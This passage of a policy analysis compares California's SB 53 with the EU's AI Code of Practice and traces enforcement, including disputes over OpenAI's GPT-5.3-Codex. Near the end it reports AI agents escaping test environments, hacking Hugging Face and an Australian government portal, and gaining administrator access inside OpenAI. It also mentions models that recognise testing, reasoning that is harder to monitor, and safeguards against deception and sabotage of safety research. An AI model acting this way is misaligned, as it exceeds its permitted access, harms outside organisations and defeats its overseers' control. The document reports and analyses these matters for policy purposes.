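By late August, Wiener was telling reporters that he was negotiating with tech opponents before a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The committee approved the bill on August 29, and amendments followed on September 2 and 5.

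Bay Area journalists had little doubt that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Winshell (2025) said so in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, and KQED made the same point in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

There is good evidence that the trade groups prompted the move to summaries, because they asked for it in July and thanked Wiener for it in September. The evidence is weaker for the removal of the clauses on testers' access and on the reasons for a release, since the committee's list of changes does not mention either one separately. Granting the request for high-level summaries would naturally have removed both clauses, so the trade groups are the most likely source of those cuts too. But Wiener was also trying to win over Governor Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill, and may have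 made some of the cuts for that reason.

The trade groups asked for at least 60 days to correct violations without a penalty. The July draft had allowed 30 days, but that provision had disappeared and Wiener did not restore it. The law therefore became stricter on lateness, even as the rest of it became more lenient.

### Which complaints the law answers

The table matches complaints about system cards from reporters, campaigners, researchers and legislators to clauses of SB 53. Letters in brackets refer to subdivisions of section 22757.12 unless the table gives another section.

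| Complaint | Clause that answers it | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The card is missing or late | (c)(1) and (c)(2): publish by the time of deployment | Publish nothing for a model at or below 10^26 operations |
| The developer calls the release an experiment | 22757.11(e): definition of "deploy" | Argue that the release was mainly for evaluation |
| The developer decides which releases are major | 22757.11(i) and (a)(6): compute threshold and published criteria for updates | Choose the criteria for updates |
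| The card is short or vague | (c)(2): four summaries | Write a sentence or two on each |
| Cards have no standard form | None | Use any format |
| The card leaves out who tested the model | (c)(2)(C): extent of third-party involvement | Omit names, dates, access and constraints |
| The conclusion is stronger than the evidence | None in (c) | Leave out its reasoning |
| Outsiders can't reproduce the tests | None | Keep its methods private |
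| The card is out of date | (c)(1) and (c)(2), if the developer substantially modifies the model | Leave the card as it is after smaller changes |
| The developer edits the card without explanation | None; (b)(2) covers only the safety framework | Change the card without giving a reason |
| The developer broke its own framework | (a): comply with it; (c)(2)(D): summarize steps taken | Describe its compliance in its own words |
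| The card ignores harm to individual users | None | Report only on catastrophic risks |

SB 53 best addresses complaints about late publication, which an aide could check by comparing dates. It prohibits delays like those of Google's card and OpenAI's report on Deep Research, provided the model is large enough. It does least for readers like Mowshowitz, who have a card but doubt its conclusions. They can cite the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements, but a company can make a weak argument in good faith without making a false statement.

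Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Lawmakers could require a change log for system cards, as they already require a published justification when a large developer makes a material change to its framework. Anthropic keeps such a log voluntarily. Requiring the names of testers and the dates of their access would add one line to the statute. Standard formats would be harder to require, because a form that suits today's tests for biological weapons might be out of date within a year.

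California is reconsidering the law, but mostly not its requirements for transparency reports. On September 18, 2026, after the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists outside evaluators, independent verification of safety frameworks, a way to shut models down, and wider reporting of incidents. The state published its recommendations on November 18, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). Verification could make reports more trustworthy, but it would not by itself require developers to tell the public more about their tests.

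### Applying the law to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, is a useful test of what SB 53 would have required if it had been in force that day, because critics of late system cards cited that release most. Google broke no California reporting law, since SB 53 did not yet exist in this form.

Google would have been far above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, because the law counts affiliates' revenue and Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

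The compute threshold is much harder to apply, because Google has not published how much computing power it used to train the model. A rough guess is about 10^26 operations, but the true figure could be three or more times higher or lower. The July 8 draft proposed a finding that 10^26 operations captured the current frontier of development, and Google was presenting Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model. On the other hand, MultiState wrote that September that very few models had reached the threshold, and a company with efficient methods can build a leading model with less computation than its rivals. The odds that the law would have covered the model are roughly even.

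If Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the threshold, Google would not have had to publish a report on it, regardless of how capable the model was or how many people used it. Under the July draft, Google would probably have had to publish one anyway if it had trained any other model above the threshold. Wiener's narrowing of the bill could therefore have determined whether Google had to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

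Developers don't have to disclose how much computing power they used to train a model. If a company releases a model without a report, a watchdog can't tell whether the company broke the law or the model was too small to be covered. OpenAI's explanation for publishing no card for GPT-4.1, that it was "not a frontier model", would be just as difficult to check. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify them. Requiring developers to state whether each new model exceeds 10^26 operations would solve most of the problem without revealing much to competitors.

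If the model was above the threshold, Google would have had to argue that the release was not a deployment. The release fits the basic definition because Google made the model available for use by members of the public, who are third parties. Google would have relied on the exclusion for developing or evaluating a model, since it had described the release as an experiment to collect feedback.

The word "primary" is a problem for Google. Nearly every software company collects feedback from its users, so if that were enough, almost no release would count as a deployment. Google had also said publicly that it wanted more people to have the model, which sounds more like distribution than evaluation. Most of its free users were presumably trying to write an email or fix code, and did not think of themselves as testers.

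Google's argument would have been stronger before it opened the model to free users, and a court might have accepted it for a small group of volunteers who had agreed to report problems. The text also does not make clear whether the developer's or the user's purpose matters. But Google would probably have lost on either reading for a release to hundreds of millions of people. The British parliamentarians later asked Google for a definition of deployment that covered any publicly accessible model. SB 53 comes close to that, and Wiener's draft had this wording by July 8, more than seven weeks before they published their letter.

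If the model was large enough, Google would probably have had to publish a report on March 25. The shortest lawful version might have fitted on a page. It would have listed Google's web address, a contact form, the model's release date, languages, kinds of output and intended uses, and a link to the terms of use. A few sentences would then have covered the catastrophic risks Google had assessed under its framework and what it found. If Google had finished its cybersecurity tests by then, those sentences would have included the early warning about cyberattacks that committee staff later quoted.

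The sentence on outside testers would have been the most informative. The UK AI Security Institute received the model only after its release, so Google could not have counted the institute as a tester. If none of the private testers had started by then either, Google would have had to write something like "no third-party evaluators were involved before release", which is roughly what parliamentarians and reporters spent five months trying to find out. But if private testers had taken part, Google could have written that outside experts helped to assess the model, without saying who they were, how long they had or what they were allowed to try.

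Google's first card would have been late and probably also incomplete, because it did not mention outside testers. The law requires companies to report the "extent" of outside testers' involvement, which most naturally means saying so if there were none, though a company that used none might argue that it had nothing to summarize. In other respects, the six-page card would have more than met the requirements.

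### How Wiener and the press described voluntary reporting

The Legislature sounds like the critics in one sentence of the enacted law's findings, which declares that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It concludes that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. The July draft's only mention of voluntary reporting was of the companies' promises.

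The Legislature thus became more critical of voluntary reporting while reducing what the law would require. The word "standardized" is especially hard to reconcile with the operative text, which lists topics for developers to cover but sets no standard for covering them.

The finding doesn't mention any company, model or critic. It matches what reporters had written about Google and OpenAI that spring, and the committee staff's observation that model cards vary widely. Its drafters may have had the delayed Gemini card in mind, but the text doesn't establish that. The finding is evidence that legislators accepted the complaint in general terms, but it doesn't show that a particular article or briefing persuaded them.

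Wiener usually made a gentler argument. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the week after the bill passed, his office wrote that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models, and that SB 53 would codify those commitments "to establish a level playing field and ensure greater accountability". The phrase "level playing field" implies that some companies were doing less than others, but the release does not mention a late or missing card, and it credits several California developers with "industry-leading safety practices".

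When Wiener announced the transparency provisions, Zeff (2025) wrote in *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* (TechCrunch, July 9) that California would be the first state to impose meaningful transparency requirements on leading AI developers, which he expected to include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. While the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* noted that many companies published safety reports, but did so "at will", and that the reports were "not always consistent".

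Meta had by then told TechCrunch that SB 53 was a step toward the balanced regulation the company supported. Meta's position is easier to understand given how little the final version required, even of a company that had not been publishing detailed cards.

Wiener's office presented the lack of detail as a tradeoff for making the disclosures public. It compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. His office wrote that California's disclosures would be "more high level" but available for anyone to read.

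## What the EU Code of Practice requires, and who gets to read it

Wiener's office was broadly right about how California and Europe differ. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send regulators a far more detailed account of a model than SB 53 requires, but they have to publish only a summary, and only in some circumstances. They must address many of the complaints outside readers have made about system cards, but mostly in a document those readers can't see.

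### A voluntary code for binding duties

The Code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act makes the underlying duties mandatory. Since August 2, 2025, companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". Companies must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of such models, evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to a question-and-answer page by the Commission. The Act presumes systemic risk when a company has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the EU rules can cover models that SB 53 does not.

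The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the Code gives companies one detailed way to meet them. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies in September 2026 that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which commits it to sending the Commission's AI Office a safety report for each new model with systemic risk. Meta, which is not on the list, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the AI Act. It still has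 to obey the Act.

According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office could enforce the rules from 2026 for new models but only from 2027 for existing ones. The 2027 date applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released in March 2025.

### What a Model Report contains

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Safety and Security chapter, ask for a document called a Safety and Security Model Report. A signatory must include:

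- a description of the model, how the company trained it, how people are expected to use it, and the standing instructions the company gives it;
- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to go ahead;
- all test results that bear on systemic risk, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored each test;
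- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards in place and the limits of the safety measures;
- the access and resources that the company gave to its own testers and to outside ones;
- a high-level plan for developing the model over the next six months;
- anything about the model that materially changes the wider risks, such as reasoning that people find harder to read.

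Wiener's drafts of SB 53 would have made two of these items public, the reasoning behind a release and the testers' access, but he cut both. The random samples go further than his drafts did. They prevent a company from picking only flattering examples, so an official can read what the model did and judge whether the score is fair.

The second item on the list would help most in a dispute like the one over Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic would have to tell the AI Office why it was confident that the model stayed below the company's threshold for speeding up AI research, and what would undermine that confidence. If METR's estimate met one of those conditions, Anthropic would have to update its report. Zvi Mowshowitz had to work out for himself what evidence would count against Anthropic's conclusion.

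A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The company can't redact anything unless a national security law requires it to. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company must hand over an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risks. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the release, one day later than this extension would have allowed.

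Companies must also keep the report current. For their most capable models, they must normally send an update at least every six months, and sooner if something materially undermines their case for the model's safety. Each update must include a change log explaining what changed and why. SB 53 has no such rule for system cards.

### The rules for outside testers

Signatories of the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before its release, unless one of two exceptions applies. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a company could comply by stating that no outsider had tested its model.

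One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the AI Office already has a report on, or than some models released before the Code. A new flagship would rarely qualify, because a qualifying model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm.

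The other exception is for companies that look for evaluators and find none. They have to start looking early, and Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example. These companies may still release the model, but they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk, and explain themselves in the Model Report. This could become a large loophole, because few groups have the skills and security to test frontier models, and a company in a hurry has little reason to search hard.

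To count as independent, an evaluator can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. It's less clear whether a group that charges the developer a fee would qualify. A firm that earned most of its income from one AI company presumably wouldn't, while a government body such as UK AISI should qualify easily.

Evaluators also need enough time and access. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, access should include the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under these terms, UK AISI's late work on Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have counted as a pre-release evaluation.

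Outside critics may gain more from the rules on testing after release. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, again except for similarly safe ones, and publish the criteria for choosing them. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as respecting users' data, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. A researcher with this access could publish new evidence about a model without having to rely on the developer's figures. But the company still picks the researchers, and "adequate number" is open to interpretation.

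### When the public gets a summary

Signatories don't have to publish the full Model Report, but they must publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary should describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, and signatories may remove material to protect security or sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for models that qualify as similarly safe.

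The Code does not specify who decides what is "necessary". In practice, a company will decide first, and the AI Office may disagree. A developer could argue that regulators and outside evaluators already have the full report, so the public has nothing to add. The best reply is that outsiders catch mistakes, as Governor Newsom's experts argued. A regulator would probably accept this reply for a flagship model, but the wording is loose enough for a developer to dispute it.

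Even a company that agrees to publish a summary has no deadline for doing so, and the summary doesn't have to mention outside testers. PauseAI's two main complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro were about the timing of publication and outside testers.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Transparency chapter has its own document, the Model Documentation Form. It covers the model's size and architecture, its release date, intended uses and license, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy training used. Companies fill it in whether or not their models pose systemic risk.

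The form marks who is entitled to each item. Downstream companies, which build products on someone else's model, get what they need to use it properly and meet their own legal duties. The AI Office and national authorities get their information on request. The drafters encourage model developers to consider publishing some or all of the form, but publication is voluntary.

In the dispute over GPT-4.1, outsiders had no compute figure to check. For a model covered by these rules, the AI Office could request that figure, but a watchdog group could not.

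### One release, three readers

Suppose a large American company that has signed the whole Code releases its new flagship model, trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, in California and Europe on the same day. An outside group tested the model for four weeks and found that it often recognized when it was being tested. The company released it anyway because it trusted its monitoring. The table shows what each reader would be entitled to see that day under the rules described here.

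| Information | Outside reader, under the EU rules alone | AI Office | California resident, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Perhaps a high-level summary, with no deadline | Full results, methods and random samples | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results |
| Why the company released the model | Nothing | A detailed justification | Nothing |
| Who tested it | Nothing | The testers' access, the reasons for choosing them, and any available report | The extent of outside involvement |
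| What the outside group found | Nothing specific | Its report, if available and not confidential | Only what the company's summary includes |
| Computing power used | Nothing | The figure, on request | Nothing |
| Training data | A public summary | More detail, on request | Nothing under SB 53 |

If the company used the 15-day extension, the AI Office would at first receive only the justification and the changes to the wider risks. It might not learn of the testers' finding until three weeks later, when many Europeans were already using the model.

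In practice, members of the public in Europe and California would read the same website. A researcher in Berlin therefore benefits from California's law, while a Californian gets little from Europe's beyond whatever summary the company publishes. For a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, California would require no report, so the only one available would be the summary that Europe requires in some cases.

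Unlike most readers of a public system card, the AI Office can compare it with the much fuller evidence in the Model Report. If a company leaves its worst result out of the card, the AI Office should notice. But EU confidentiality rules restrict what it can tell anyone else, so a critic who suspects an omission may never find out whether they were right.

### Who shaped the text

The Commission had outsiders write the Code. In a statement accompanying the final Safety and Security chapter in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, whom the Commission had appointed nine months earlier. Rishi Bommasani, an established critic of developers' disclosures who had worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the California report, was a vice-chair of the group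 that wrote the Transparency chapter. The group drafted a documentation form that developers can keep from the public. It had to work within the Act, which entitles regulators and downstream companies to the documentation but gives the public only the training summary.

The experts released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final version that July. The first was closer to an outline, with open questions for participants. By the third, they wanted companies to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk before release, including tests of the model, unless the model was similar to one already known to be safe. The final version still requires an outside group to test what the model can do, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge whether its overall case for release is sound.

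The rule on publication changed less. The third draft already tied public disclosure to whether it was necessary for assessing and reducing risk.

It is hard to say who was responsible for narrowing the role of outside assessors. In the opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs asked participants and observers for written comments by March 30 through a dedicated survey. Unlike the California committee's analyses, the final chapter of the Code does not link any change to the people who asked for it. Developers had an obvious interest in a narrower duty, but that doesn't show they caused the change.

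A dispute over which risks companies must assess is easier to trace. The third draft put risks to fundamental rights on a list that companies could merely consider. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (March 2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, objected that risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy were "the core of the systemic risks" that companies had to assess. In the final version, companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their list of systemic risks, but only four risks are always on that list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can still consider discrimination, for example, and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

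The letter's supporters therefore got part of what they wanted. The final wording doesn't prove they caused the change, since both the letter and the Code quote the Act's definition of systemic risk.

In early July 2025, executives at dozens of European companies, including Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused to pause the rules on general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the Code anyway.

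The Code doesn't seem to include criticism of any particular system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card only five days before comments on the third draft were due, so complaints about the missing card came too late for most submissions. The drafters could have considered them before July, but the final chapter doesn't mention any developer's card. It names one outside study, RAND's report on securing model weights, as an example of relevant security guidance.

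### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, which also opened online tools for complaints and whistleblowers. An outside reader who thinks a developer has broken the rules can now submit evidence through these tools, though the submission is confidential.

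The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, but sources disagree on the date. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The more likely date is August 24, given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

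In one set, the AI Office asked leading developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.

Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, while Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. Requests about general-purpose models fall under a different article, and the Act allows fines for failing to comply with them, so the companies probably had to answer despite the title. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all of them replied.

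By October, several outlets were describing an EU "investigation" of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped their tests and attacked other organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the AI Act covers such models, since some lawyers argue it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an unnamed Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

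That reading would let the Commission act on the Hugging Face break-in, but it would also, awkwardly, give the regulator authority over a test only after the test had gone badly wrong. Companies that signed the Code promised more, agreeing to assess risks throughout development. But the Code is voluntary, so the Commission would still need a breach of the Act to impose a fine.

On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen told Portuguese reporters that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She said the Commission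 could still open a formal investigation, so the October headlines were premature.

Her remark about the press is unusually direct evidence of outside influence, because officials rarely admit that they learned from journalists what a company should have told them. However, the reporting was about incidents, not faults in a system card.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked in November about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. This question is closer to what system cards usually cover. Senator Blumenthal had raised the same point about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, citing researchers' posts. The Commission may have followed the same discussion, but it didn't identify the reports.

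The Code lists less readable reasoning as an example of what belongs in a Model Report, so a signatory should already have covered it. OpenAI may have said too little in its report, or officials may have wanted to compare the report with newer evidence, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing it.

The Commission appears not to have opened a formal proceeding against any model provider or fined one by early December 2026. It was still working on the procedure for such cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

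Campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission had started on part of this, saying in September that it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

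## Complaints to enforcers: the Midas Project, OpenAI and SB 53

In January 2026, SB 53 made large developers' safety frameworks legally binding in California. Within about six weeks, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. As of December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have acted on that allegation. He sued OpenAI in November over a different matter, the Hugging Face break-in, and the two laws named on the front of the complaint both long predate SB 53.

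### The rules a critic can use

Under section 22757.12(a), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow from the company's assessments, and the risks from using models inside the company. The company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards itself, and can be fined if it doesn't follow them.

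A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require it to publish before making the change, so it could apparently drop a safeguard on the day it releases a model and tell the public four weeks later.

SB 53 separately prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim can still violate it.

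The exception applies only to statements. If a company honestly misreads its own framework and announces that it complied, it may escape a penalty for the announcement. It has no equivalent defense for failing to comply, although a court would presumably consider an honest mistake when deciding how severe the violation was.

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited statement, fails to publish a required document or fails to report a safety incident. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers small developers, but the law sets no penalty for those that violate it. The law also doesn't explain how to count violations, so a release without required safeguards might be one violation or one for each missing safeguard.

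Large developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's rules. For a company of OpenAI's size, the embarrassment of losing an SB 53 case would probably matter more than the penalty.

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could publicize its allegation against OpenAI but could not seek the penalties itself. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, and a customer who had lost money might try California's Unfair Competition Law. A watchdog that had only read a system card would struggle to show such a loss. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report violations and lets anyone report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. It creates no similar channel for an outsider who thinks a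 company has broken its own framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The rating meant OpenAI considered the model capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks, especially if automated or used at scale.

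The Midas Project compared this rating with the framework, which it read as requiring special safeguards against misalignment for a model with High cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to prevent the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. If the framework did require them, OpenAI had failed to comply with it, which had been a violation of state law since January.

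OpenAI replied that the model did not need the safeguards. It had written in the system card that they are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had used the card to clarify what it meant. It also said it was "confident" in its compliance with "frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

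The Midas Project and OpenAI therefore agreed on the High rating, and OpenAI's defense did not depend on having the extra safeguards. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were required only if the model was autonomous enough and, if so, whether it was.

On the second point, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI relied on these indirect tests because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still working on better methods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

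Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, also rejected OpenAI's explanation. He wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be blaming unclear criteria when it should have either admitted that it had not followed its plan or updated the plan before the release. After reading the documents, he wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, so Calvin knew the law well, but he also had an interest in its strict enforcement.

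### Testing the two readings

OpenAI's version of the rule makes some sense as a policy. A model that can find software flaws but loses track of its task after an hour has fewer opportunities to carry out a harmful plan of its own than one that can work for days. A company could reasonably reserve its strictest safeguards for models that can both find flaws and work for days.

If the framework had always meant this, OpenAI complied as long as the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's benchmark evidence is only suggestive, because even the model that works best on its own may not be able to do so for long. In court, Bonta would have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework, so OpenAI would not have to prove that the model lacked autonomy.

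OpenAI's position is still uncomfortable because it relied on something it could not measure well when it skipped a safeguard. A cautious developer would apply the safeguard until it had a better test. But SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, which may allow it to rely on expert judgment when the tests are weak.

If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI broke the law on the day of the release, and the system card could not fix this. Under SB 53, a developer changes its framework by publishing the modified version with a justification, and an explanation in one model's system card does not do that. OpenAI would have to argue that it had clarified the rule without materially changing it, which would be difficult if the claimed clarification removed a whole set of safeguards from its newest coding model.

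The hardest case is the one OpenAI described, in which the wording was ambiguous. The law has no special rule for interpreting a company's framework. When a contract is unclear, courts often favor the reading that is worse for the party that wrote it, and the Legislature told courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. But courts are also reluctant to penalize someone who followed a reasonable reading of an unclear rule.

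It would be better to hold developers to the stricter reading. Otherwise the companies with the vaguest frameworks would face the least legal risk, and every company would have a reason to make its next version vaguer. A developer can easily avoid the problem by rewriting unclear passages before a release. The Midas Project likewise argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before it released the model. OpenAI's admission that the text was ambiguous strengthens this argument, because the company evidently knew about the problem when it wrote the card.

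Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. This describes the law fairly, but it also means that even a victory for the Midas Project might have achieved little beyond making OpenAI amend one paragraph of its framework.

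The false-statement rule would probably not have helped Bonta much. OpenAI had published its interpretation along with the model and had acknowledged the limits of its tests. Bonta would have had to show that OpenAI's claim of compliance was misleading, and OpenAI could have argued that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to have safeguards it had never built would have a much weaker defense.

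OpenAI also enabled the complaint by disclosing in the card that it had made autonomy a condition. If the company had published only the High rating and a general assurance that it had followed its framework, the Midas Project could still have asked about the missing safeguards, but would have had no explanation to challenge.

### No public answer from the attorney general

A representative of Bonta's office told Fortune that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

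There appears to have been no public lawsuit, settlement or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex by December 2026. The House Democrats raised the same issue in their August letter to OpenAI.

Outsiders can't tell whether Bonta declined to pursue the complaint, investigated it and found no violation, or is still investigating. If he declined, he may have had ordinary reasons. The case would have depended on a disputed reading of a technical document, the maximum penalty was small, and nobody had shown that the missing safeguards had caused any harm.

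They also can't tell how many other complaints the office has received about compliance with SB 53. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of reports from employees. The law requires no such summary of complaints from outsiders, and a watchdog that sends a well-documented one may never learn whether anyone read it.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to a lawsuit

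In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. That month he also said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

On September 30, Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks. The press release, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), does not name a statute as the basis for the investigation. Bonta said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. He also said his office was monitoring the industry's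 compliance with California laws, which would include SB 53.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were getting out and misusing other people's systems. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

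The complaint includes OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Greg Casar, a member of the House minority, had asked the company for a similar count in August and had not received one. OpenAI evidently found an enforcer with subpoena power harder to put off, although it may also have known more by the autumn.

Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". These incidents were losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The known cases vary a good deal. In June, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*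 (2026). In another incident, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

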